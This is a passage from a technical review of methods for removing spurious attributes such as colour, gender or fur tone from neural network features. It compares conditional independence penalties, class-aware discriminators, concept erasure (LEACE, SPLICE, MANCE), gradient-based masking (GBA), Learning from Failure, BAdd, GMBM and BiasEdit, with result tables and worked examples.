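| Hilbert–Schmidt criterion (HSIC) | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

Conditioning on the class improved every result, and all six conditional versions beat the network without debiasing. Four of the six unconditional versions did worse than that network.

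Every cross was green, but some were slightly greener than others because Reimers and colleagues had added noise to the hue of each pixel. They used the average colour of the image as the bias attribute, so these small differences probably let the conditional penalties detect when a network used colour, which they could not have done if every cross had been exactly the same green. The researchers also helped all the methods by choosing the settings on unbiased validation images, which are often unavailable in practice.

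A more realistic test used photographs of cats and dogs with dark or light fur. There were eleven training sets of 2,469 images each. Across these sets, the share of dogs with dark fur rose from 0% to 100%, and the share of cats with light fur rose with it. The test set was balanced. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs.

| Dogs with dark fur | No debiasing | HSIC, independence | HSIC, given the class |
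|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Demanding full independence caused no loss when fur colour and animal were uncorrelated, and a loss of up to 4.1 points in the table when they were correlated. This favours Kurmi and colleagues' explanation that the correlation causes the damage. It doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10S, because fur colour may be less useful for telling cats from dogs than colour is for telling apart the objects in CIFAR-10.

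The conditional penalty avoided the loss, but it improved on no debiasing by at most 1.8 points in these rows. At 0% and 100%, where each animal had only one fur colour, it scored 61.5% and 61.6%, about the same as no debiasing.

### Discriminators that receive the class

Adversarial training can have the same conditional goal if the discriminator receives the true class along with the features. In the earlier calculation, a discriminator given only the class has a loss of 0.20. When the class is an input, this loss is the same whether or not the features also reveal the class, so the extractor cannot raise it by removing class information. Only information about colour beyond what the class predicts can lower the loss further, and the reversed gradient acts on that information.

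The way the discriminator receives the class label matters. One older method that Reimers and colleagues tested on the crosses and squares gave the adversary the label, yet it scored 74.7% for shape and 75.0% for colour, lower than with no debiasing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, argue that appending the label to the features is not enough. In a discriminator's first layer, an appended label can only add a constant for each class, but how the features indicate the bias attribute may differ between classes. Their discriminator therefore has a shared layer and one layer for each class. It adds the shared layer's output to that of the layer for the sample's true class, and predicts the bias attribute from the sum.

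The experiments used two text datasets. In Moji, the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the bias attribute was whether the language resembled African American or Standard American English, with a skew of 0.8. In Bios, the task was to recognise 28 professions from biographies, and the bias attribute combined gender and economic status. Fairness is 100 minus a measure of how much the share of correctly classified samples in each class differs between groups. For each method, the table shows the fairest model that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on the development data.

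| Discriminator | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Standard | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Class appended to the features | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| Separate discriminator per class | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and class-specific layers | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

The new discriminator beat the standard one on all four measures, but with only five runs per method the evidence is modest. The clearest benefit was stability. On Moji, the standard discriminator's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, compared with 0.5 for the new one. On Bios, the two differed by less than the variation between runs, and separate discriminators gave the fairest model.

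A larger discriminator without class information did not achieve the same fairness, so the improvement did not come from the extra parameters. Han and colleagues also gave rare combinations of class and attribute more weight when they trained the new discriminator. This balancing helps when measuring encoded bias, but it did not improve their results. They suggest that the main network still learned mostly from the majority group in each class.

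### Erasing an attribute while keeping the class

Researchers can also remove an attribute from frozen features after training, as LEACE does. This too can weaken class information if the directions that encode the attribute and the class overlap. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE to prevent this. Like LEACE, SPLICE prevents linear probes from predicting the attribute, but it also exactly preserves the covariance between each feature and the class.

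Suppose two uncorrelated features, x₁ and x₂, each have a variance of 1. Colour is correlated only with x₁, and the covariances of the two features with the class are 0.90 and 0.44. LEACE sets x₁ to zero, which leaves covariances of 0 and 0.44. SPLICE replaces the features with 2.06x₂ and x₂, which restores 0.90 and 0.44. Both results depend only on x₂, so they contain the same information. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved more generally that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes identical predictions after either method. SPLICE can help when there is such a penalty, or when the final layer isn't retrained.

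They tested the second case on Llama language models, which they asked to continue sentences about people with various jobs. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each kind of score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

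| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the effect of factual gender. That effect still changed, because preserving a covariance does not determine how the model's final layer uses the features. The researchers also caution that SPLICE can distort the features and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

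As in the census data, hiding an attribute across all samples can expose it within classes. Suppose a score averages 1 for horses and −1 for deer, and erasure must give it the same average for colour and greyscale images. At a skew of 0.95, if the two classes mirror each other, colour horses must average 0.53 and greyscale horses 10. The few colour deer average −10, which offsets the many colour horses, so colour and greyscale images both average 0. A linear probe can't detect colour across all images, but it can easily do so among horses alone.

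He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear probes. When class and attribute are correlated, no method can remove linear information about the attribute both overall and within each class without losing linear information about the class. They therefore developed TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that removes the attribute only within classes and preserves its association with the class. It needs no class labels when applied to new images. Its guarantee covers only differences in averages, so nonlinear probes may still detect the attribute.

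*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) addresses nonlinear probes without specifying in advance what to preserve. The method relies on the hypothesis that the features of real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space, and that changes along this surface do less damage to other information. MANCE trains a nonlinear probe to predict the attribute and uses its gradient to find a change that makes the attribute harder to predict. It keeps only the part of that change that follows the directions in which neighbouring real features vary, and limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight.

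The tests of MANCE covered 13 language models and three attributes, each paired with a control property that the erasure should leave intact. When accuracy on the control property was allowed to fall by at most one percentage point, a newly trained nonlinear probe still beat a majority guess by an average of 19.1 points after LEACE alone, and by 1.5 points after LEACE followed by MANCE. For INLP, another linear method, adding MANCE reduced this margin from 15.2 to 1.8 points.

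The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second linear step. With the same one-point limit, it left 1.6 points and stayed within the limit in 33 of the 39 cases. A variant that took steps in any direction left 5.7 points and stayed within the limit in 20 cases, which supports restricting steps to the surface.

Gender in biographies was the hardest of the three attributes to remove, with profession as the control. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five points, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe's accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 models. Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, which can also use class labels to protect the class, did not reach chance in any of them. The probes covered biographies from all professions together, so men and women in the same profession may still have been distinguishable.

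Correlation between attributes remained an obstacle on CelebA, where Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes in turn and measured the effect on five others. MANCE++ kept that effect within one percentage point for 39 of the erased attributes when the five others were those least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

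## Using the discriminator's right and wrong answers to mask features

Plain adversarial training reduces accuracy. To avoid this, Kurmi and colleagues developed gradient-based activation (GBA), which sets some of the feature extractor's outputs to zero before they reach the classifier. GBA chooses these features based on which ones the discriminator used and whether the discriminator's answer was right.

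### The masking rule

For each training image, GBA works as follows:

1. The discriminator predicts the bias attribute from the features f. It computes one score, called a logit, for each value of the attribute and answers with the value that has the highest logit.
2. Backpropagation gives g, the gradient of the winning logit with respect to the features. Where g is positive, increasing the feature would strengthen the discriminator's answer.
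3. An indicator, ind, is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
4. The mask drops every feature for which g × ind is positive.
5. The classifier receives the remaining features, and adversarial training continues with gradient reversal.

Suppose f = (2, 1, 3) and g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). If the discriminator is right, the mask drops the first and third features, and the classifier receives (0, 1, 0). If the discriminator is wrong, the mask drops the second feature, and the classifier receives (2, 0, 3).

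Only the sign of the gradient matters, so the mask treats a gradient of 0.1 the same as one of 0.5. On their poster, Kurmi and colleagues describe the second half of the rule as emphasising the features behind a wrong answer. But the mask can't increase a feature, so it emphasises these features only by removing others.

### The reasons for the rule

Kurmi and colleagues argue that when the discriminator is right, it is using features correlated with the bias attribute, and masking these forces the classifier to learn from other features. When it is wrong, they argue, it must be using features that contain no information about the bias attribute. For example, if the discriminator labels a colour image of a deer as greyscale, it has probably used features that identify the deer, so the classifier should keep them.

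The first reason conflicts with their own account of the discriminator. If the discriminator relies on the class, it classifies a colour horse correctly because it detects the horse. The mask then removes the features that identify the horse. In CIFAR-10S, 95% of the training images are bias-aligned, as this one is.

Kurmi and colleagues reply that masking also protects these features from the adversarial loss. Multiplying a feature by zero blocks any gradient that would reach it through the mask, so gradient reversal cannot damage it on that image. This works only if the discriminator's loss is also computed from the masked features. If the discriminator learns from the full features, the reversed gradient reaches all of them. They write that the masked features are "used for the training in the adversarial manner", but their figure shows the mask filtering what the classifier receives.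 Even if the protection works, the mask also prevents the classification loss from improving a masked feature on that image.

A made-up example shows both effects. The four features stand for horse shape, deer shape, colour and greyscale, and the discriminator relies mainly on shape. Its logit for "colour" has weights (2, −2, 1, −1), and its logit for "greyscale" has the opposite weights.

| Image | Features | Discriminator's answer | Features passed to the classifier |
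|---|---|---|---|
| Colour horse | (1, 0, 1, 0) | colour, right | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Greyscale horse | (1, 0, 0, 1) | colour, wrong | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Greyscale deer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | greyscale, right | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Colour deer | (0, 1, 1, 0) | greyscale, wrong | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

The colour and greyscale features never reach the classifier, as intended, but the shape features reach it only from conflicting images. The objection is therefore correct about aligned images. The classifier still learns the right rule, but from far fewer images, since only one in twenty is conflicting. In practice, the mask should remove less useful information than in the example. The discriminator only needs to separate the mostly-colour classes from the mostly-greyscale ones, so the mask may leave features that distinguish a horse from the other mostly-colour classes.

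### What the mask depends on

With two attribute values, the mask removes the features that push the discriminator towards the true attribute, whether or not its answer was right. This is because cross-entropy training changes the final weights of the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so a feature that raises one logit usually lowers the other. For a colour image, the mask drops the features that raise the "colour" logit if the answer is right, and those that lower the "greyscale" logit if it is wrong, and these are the same features. In the table, both colour images lose the horse and colour features, and both greyscale images lose the other two.

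The mask can therefore reveal the attribute. Suppose a fifth feature is always 1 and slightly raises the "colour" logit. After masking, it is 0 for colour images and 1 for greyscale ones, so the classifier could use it as a colour label during training.

On this description, GBA also seems related to the domain-independent network of Wang and colleagues, which has separate final layers for colour and greyscale images and adds their scores at test time. With a linear classifier and a fixed linear discriminator, GBA trains one set of classifier weights on colour images and another on greyscale images. If the mask is off at test time, each class score is the sum of the two sets' contributions. This is only roughly true of real networks, but the similarity may help explain why the two methods have almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10S.

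### Masking at test time

GBA needs the true bias attribute to set ind, but that attribute may be unknown when the classifier is in use. Kurmi and colleagues do not explain in their paper, poster or project page whether or how they compute the mask at test time. Anyone reusing the method should check the code linked on the project page.

In the horse-and-deer example, a classifier tested without a mask gets all four images right because it has learned to use only the shape features. If the mask uses the true attribute, as in training, the classifier receives only zeros for both colour horses and greyscale deer, so it cannot tell them apart. Masking as if the discriminator were always right turns a greyscale horse into (0, 0, 0, 1), which leaves only the greyscale feature. Testing without a mask therefore works best here, although a real classifier would then receive combinations of features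 that it did not encounter in training.

Using the true attribute would also complicate comparisons with methods such as domain-independent training and plain adversarial training, which can classify a test image without knowing whether it belongs to the colour or the greyscale group.

### The discriminator's accuracy under GBA

The discriminator's accuracy on features trained with GBA was near zero for conflicting samples but stayed high for aligned samples, unlike with plain adversarial training. Kurmi and colleagues reasonably interpret the high aligned accuracy as a sign that masking preserved the class features. Features can still encode a good deal of bias information when conflicting accuracy is near zero, so the classifier's results are better evidence of what GBA achieved.

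### Results on four datasets

The table shows the classifier's mean accuracy in percent, with the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy in brackets. Kurmi and colleagues did not report the gap for Colored MNIST. Group DRO uses attribute labels to train for the group with the worst results. Learning from Failure is Nam and colleagues' method.

| Method | CIFAR-10S | CIFAR-I | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, heavy makeup | Colored MNIST, skew 0.95 | Colored MNIST, skew 0.98 |
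|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 88.43 (12.45) | 78.67 (18.55) | 73.97 (33.23) | 61.95 (60.98) | 77.63 | 62.29 |
| Adversarial training | 86.80 (0.37) | 80.63 (9.78) | 78.08 (30.65) | 62.93 (58.28) | 80.35 | 64.83 |
| Learning from Failure | 79.49 (21.69) | 71.93 (30.14) | 84.55 (8.61) | 64.69 (38.31) | 85.39 | 80.48 |
| Domain-independent | 92.12 (0.52) | 83.26 (10.25) | 85.11 (7.44) | 61.56 (36.64) | 65.82 | 45.39 |
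| Group DRO | – | – | 85.55 (8.27) | 62.76 (33.04) | 84.50 | 76.30 |
| GBA | 92.00 (0.10) | 84.41 (9.35) | 86.98 (7.39) | 65.64 (31.70) | 87.92 | 79.11 |

GBA was more accurate than plain adversarial training in every column. On CIFAR-10S, it recovered 5.2 points of accuracy and kept the gap close to zero. Domain-independent training did equally well there. Its mean accuracy was 0.12 points higher and its gap 0.42 points larger, but both differences are within the reported variation.

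GBA had the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-I. The reported mean of 84.41% is slightly above 84.14%, the average of its accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples, which still differed by more than nine points. GBA's advantage over domain-independent training was much larger on Colored MNIST, where the bias attribute has ten values and the link between the two methods no longer holds.

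The results for heavy makeup were the weakest. Accuracy on aligned samples fell from 92.44% without debiasing to 81.49% with GBA, while accuracy on conflicting samples rose from 31.46% to 49.79%. Some loss on aligned samples is expected when a classifier stops using gender as a shortcut. But accuracy on conflicting samples was still no better than chance, so the classifier had not learned to recognise makeup reliably without relying on gender.

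At a skew of 0.98 on Colored MNIST, GBA scored 79.11%, lower than the 80.48% for Learning from Failure. The difference is smaller than GBA's standard deviation of 1.6 points, but it contradicts Kurmi and colleagues' claim that their model outperformed recent methods on this dataset. Their figures for Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST are identical to those published by Nam and colleagues, so they probably did not run the two methods side by side.

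The comparison on heavy makeup is also uncertain. Nam and colleagues reported a mean accuracy of 66.20% for their method, slightly above GBA's 65.64%, but Kurmi and colleagues reported 64.69% for the same method, which is below GBA's.

Kurmi and colleagues write that GBA was 5% better on average than Learning from Failure, the second-best method. Its average lead across the table's six columns is 4.9 points, but most of that comes from CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-I, where GBA led by 12.5 points on each. On the other four tests, the average lead was 1.1 points.

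### What the ablations show

To test their reasoning, Kurmi and colleagues compared GBA with two simpler versions on CIFAR-10S. GBA-n always masks the features behind the discriminator's answer, even when the answer is wrong. GBA-c masks them only when the answer is right and otherwise passes on all the features.

| Version | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Aligned | Conflicting | Mean | Gap |
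|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBA-n | drop the features used | drop the features used | 92.05% | 90.60% | 91.32% | 1.45 |
| GBA-c | drop the features used | keep everything | 90.69% | 90.06% | 90.37% | 0.63 |
| GBA | drop the features used | keep only the features used | 92.05% | 91.95% | 92.00% | 0.10 |

The gap shrinks with each version, which supports treating right and wrong answers differently. Kurmi and colleagues say that bias and accuracy both improve systematically, but GBA-c's mean accuracy is almost a point below GBA-n's.

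GBA-n is the more informative comparison because after a wrong answer it does the opposite of what should work in theory. In the horse-and-deer example, it would reduce a greyscale horse to (0, 0, 0, 1), so the classifier would never receive the horse feature. But in the experiment, GBA-n achieved 4.5 of the 5.2 points that GBA gained over plain adversarial training. Most of the gain therefore came from masking of some kind, not from using the discriminator's errors. The result also suggests that class information in real data is spread over many features, so masking some of them does less harm than in the example.

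A control with random masks would help explain this gain, because dropping random features during training is a common way to reduce overfitting and might improve accuracy by itself. A second control, GBA without the adversarial loss, would test whether the mask works by protecting class features from that loss. Kurmi and colleagues report neither control, and their ablation covers only one dataset.

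### Learning from the errors of a biased classifier

Learning from Failure also uses the errors of a biased network, but it reweights samples instead of masking features, and it needs no labels for the bias attribute. Nam and colleagues observed that when a bias attribute is easier to learn than the class, the loss on aligned samples falls quickly, while the loss on conflicting samples rises before it falls. Early errors can therefore be used to identify conflicting samples.

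The method trains two classifiers at the same time. The first should become as biased as possible, so it uses a loss that favours samples it already finds easy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, a sample with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps 10%. The biased classifier therefore learns mainly from easy samples, most of which are aligned.

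The second classifier, which should become unbiased, gives each sample the weight

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased)

where the two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers on that sample. Suppose the biased classifier gives the correct class of an aligned sample a probability of 0.99, and the second classifier gives it 0.80. The weight is then 0.04. For a conflicting sample with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.50, the weight is 0.81.

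At a skew of 0.995 on Colored MNIST, the method raised accuracy on the balanced test set from 35.34% to 63.39%. At a skew of 0.99, it scored 74.01% with the special loss and 49.90% with ordinary cross-entropy, which is about the same as no debiasing.

GBA and Learning from Failure can have similar effects. In the horse-and-deer example, GBA passes shape features to the classifier only from conflicting images, which has much the same effect as giving aligned images a weight of zero. GBA uses attribute labels to identify these features, while Learning from Failure uses the biased classifier's mistakes to infer which samples conflict with the bias.

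This inference fails when the bias attribute is a weak predictor of the class, which may explain the poor results of Learning from Failure on CIFAR-10S. A classifier given only whether an image is in colour could assign each of the five typical classes a probability of at most 0.19. If the second classifier's loss is 0.1, aligned images receive a weight of 0.94 and conflicting ones 0.98, so the method treats them almost equally. On Colored MNIST at a skew of 0.95, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.34 for aligned images and 0.98 for conflicting ones.

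Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, also found that even when only 1% of the training samples were conflicting, the biased classifier learned something about the class from them, so its errors identified conflicting samples less clearly. When they trained the biased classifier on explicit bias labels instead, the second classifier became more accurate.

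Since such labels are often unavailable, Lee and colleagues briefly train several biased classifiers from different starting points. They then remove the samples that are difficult for most of these classifiers and train the main biased classifier on the rest. Using several classifiers helps because each may detect a different part of the bias. In their tests on gender, one focused on lips and another on hairstyle.

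### Adding bias features instead of removing them

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have improved on the older baselines, but they can't be ranked directly against GBA because the papers on BAdd, GMBM and BiasEdit do not compare their methods with it.

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *BAdd*, take the opposite approach to masking. They add features that encode the bias to the classifier's features during training:

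class prediction = softmax(W(h + b) + ρ)

Here h is the main network's representation and b contains the bias features, which come from a separate network or from the attribute labels. W and ρ are the final layer's weights and constants. After this training, they retrain the final layer on h alone, so the classifier needs neither b nor the attribute at test time.

Sarridis and colleagues explain why adding bias during training can reduce it. In ordinary training, each step that helps conflicting samples makes the network rely less on the bias, which raises the loss on aligned samples. Because there are many more aligned samples, the next steps undo the progress. If b already accounts for the bias, the loss on aligned samples stays low and h can learn the class.

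For example, suppose there are two classes, horse and deer, with a skew of 0.95, and b alone gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on aligned images and 0.05 on conflicting ones. A sample's influence on h is proportional to 1 minus this probability, which is 0.05 for an aligned image and 0.95 for a conflicting one. Since there are 19 times as many aligned images, the two groups have equal total influence. Without b, every image starts with a probability of 0.5, so the aligned group has 19 times as much influence.

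The largest improvements came with extreme or multiple biases. On Biased-MNIST, where each digit has a typical background colour, BAdd scored 91.7% at a skew of 0.999, compared with 15.3% for Learning from Failure. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. When neither matched the car, accuracy fell by 63.2 points with Learning from Failure but by only 3.9 points with BAdd.

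BAdd had a smaller advantage on simpler problems. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 92.9%, the same as that of Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining.

### Several biases at once

Kurmi also helped develop Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), a method for several bias attributes, presented in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025). It is meant to address the problem that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another.

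In the first stage, GMBM trains a separate encoder for each bias attribute and adds the encoders' features to those of the main network, much as BAdd does. For each image, it gives more weight to the bias features that point in nearly the same direction as the main features.

In the second stage, the classifier receives only the main features, h. For each attribute, GMBM takes the part of the bias features that is perpendicular to h and adds a penalty of

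(∇_h L · l)²

Here L is the classification loss and l is the part of the bias features perpendicular to h. If h = (2, 0) and the bias features are (1, 1), then l = (0, 1). For a loss gradient of (−0.5, 0.3), the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, which GMBM then multiplies by a fixed weight of 0.01.

Both GBA and GMBM use gradients with respect to the features. GBA uses the discriminator's gradient to find features that encode the bias, while GMBM uses the classifier's gradient to discourage the classifier from using the bias. At test time, GMBM uses only the main network, so it needs no attribute labels.

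A small penalty can't guarantee "provable invariance" to the known biases, which is how Dwivedi and colleagues describe the result. When the classifier is confident and correct, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, and so is the penalty. A classifier that confidently recognises aligned images by their colour would therefore receive almost no penalty on them.

GMBM was tested on digits with two biases, the colour of the digit and the colour of the background. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set.

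| Skew | No debiasing | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 82.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 0.95 | 57.9% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| 0.99 | 25.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |

GMBM's advantage over BAdd is less clear on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender and the bias attributes were lipstick and heavy makeup. Dwivedi and colleagues reported accuracies on conflicting samples of 94.5% and 92.0% for GMBM, compared with 93.0% and 91.0% for BAdd. Sarridis and colleagues had reported 95.1% and 92.7% for BAdd, higher than both sets of figures. Dwivedi and colleagues used a 30% test split, so the test images may have differed between the two papers.

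### Problems with measures of bias

Dwivedi and colleagues also argue that the usual measures, balanced accuracy and accuracy on conflicting samples, can miss the combined effect of several correlated biases. Suppose the digit colour and the background colour each match the digit in 90% of images, independently of each other. Among images with an atypical background, 90% still have the typical digit colour. A classifier that used only the digit colour would be right on 90% of these background-conflicting images without recognising any digits. A test set with equal numbers of every combination of digit, digit colour and background colour would reveal the problem.

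An existing measure, Multi-Attribute Bias Amplification (MABA), does consider combinations of bias attributes. For each combination, it compares how often a label occurs in the training data with how often the classifier predicts it on the test data. Dwivedi and colleagues criticise MABA for giving rare combinations the same weight as common ones and for not separating the classifier's bias from differences between the training and test data.

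The second problem can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 95% of colour training images show horses and 5% show deer, while the test set is balanced. A perfect classifier labels 50% of colour test images as horses, which is 45 points from the training share. If a classifier relies entirely on colour, it labels 100% of them as horses and is only 5 points from the training share, so it appears less biased.

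In a similar case from the experiments, on the digits with two biases at a skew of 0.99, MABA was 14.54 without debiasing and 26.66 with GMBM, although GMBM was almost three times as accurate.

Their alternative, Scaled Bias Amplification (SBA), compares predicted shares with the true shares in the test set. It divides each absolute difference by the square root of the number of test images with that attribute, to give rare attributes more weight, but not too much, and averages the results. In the horse-and-deer case, the perfect classifier would score 0, while the one that relies on colour would score above 0.

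| Method | COCO | CelebA | Digits with two biases, skew 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| BAdd | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| GMBM | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

SBA can miss errors that cancel out. If half of the colour images show horses and half show deer, a classifier that swaps all the labels still predicts the right share of each and scores 0. Because of the division by the square root, a test set 100 times as large would also give a score one tenth as high for the same behaviour. SBA is therefore useful only alongside accuracy and for comparisons on the same test set.

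Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that GMBM needs labels for every bias attribute during training. They also take its SBA of 0.35 on CelebA, hardly lower than without debiasing, as a sign that gender was still partly entangled with makeup.

### Creating the missing samples

Other recent methods reduce the unwanted correlation in the classifier's training signal. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, 2025) computes gradients on two batches of data, one with a stronger unwanted correlation than the other, and extrapolates from the more biased gradient past the less biased one. For example, if the gradient component that favours using colour is 0.9 on the more biased batch and 0.5 on the less biased one, continuing by the same amount would reduce it to 0.1. The method, GERNE, was competitive with or better than earlier methods on five image datasets and one text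 dataset. In this paper, GBA stands for group-balanced accuracy, not gradient-based activation.

If the training data contains no conflicting samples, methods that give them more weight cannot help. GBA would face the same difficulty, since a discriminator that relies on the class would never be wrong during training. *BiasEdit* (2026) addresses this case by creating conflicting samples.

BiasEdit first uses a vision-language model to list keywords for each image. For each class, it selects the keyword that is more common in that class and gives the most information about it. In a collection of faces where most young people were women and most old people were men, it identified "woman" as the bias attribute for the class "young". An image editor then makes changes such as turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman. The classifier trains on both the original and edited images.

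The table shows the results when every training image was aligned. For each dataset, it gives accuracy on conflicting samples, then on aligned samples.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Faces | Dogs and cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.56%, 99.96% | 37.96%, 99.32% | 20.03%, 97.32% | 21.74%, 95.09% |
| Learning from Failure | 1.13%, 99.98% | 39.52%, 97.88% | 30.35%, 83.45% | 39.91%, 83.47% |
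| BiasEdit | 91.28%, 96.62% | 62.46%, 98.93% | 59.04%, 96.91% | 58.28%, 91.49% |

BiasEdit can succeed here because its pretrained models have knowledge that the training data lack, such as what an old woman looks like. The bias must be one that words can describe and the editor can change. Careful editing also matters, since mean accuracy on the faces was 62.02% when the researchers instead generated entirely new images from captions, lower than the 68.64% without debiasing.

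The paper also criticises how earlier studies chose which version of a trained network to report. Some picked the version with the highest accuracy on the conflicting test samples, which are unavailable in practice. On Waterbirds, choosing this way raised Learning from Failure's accuracy on conflicting samples from 39.91% to 71.58% but lowered its accuracy on aligned samples from 83.47% to 63.64%.
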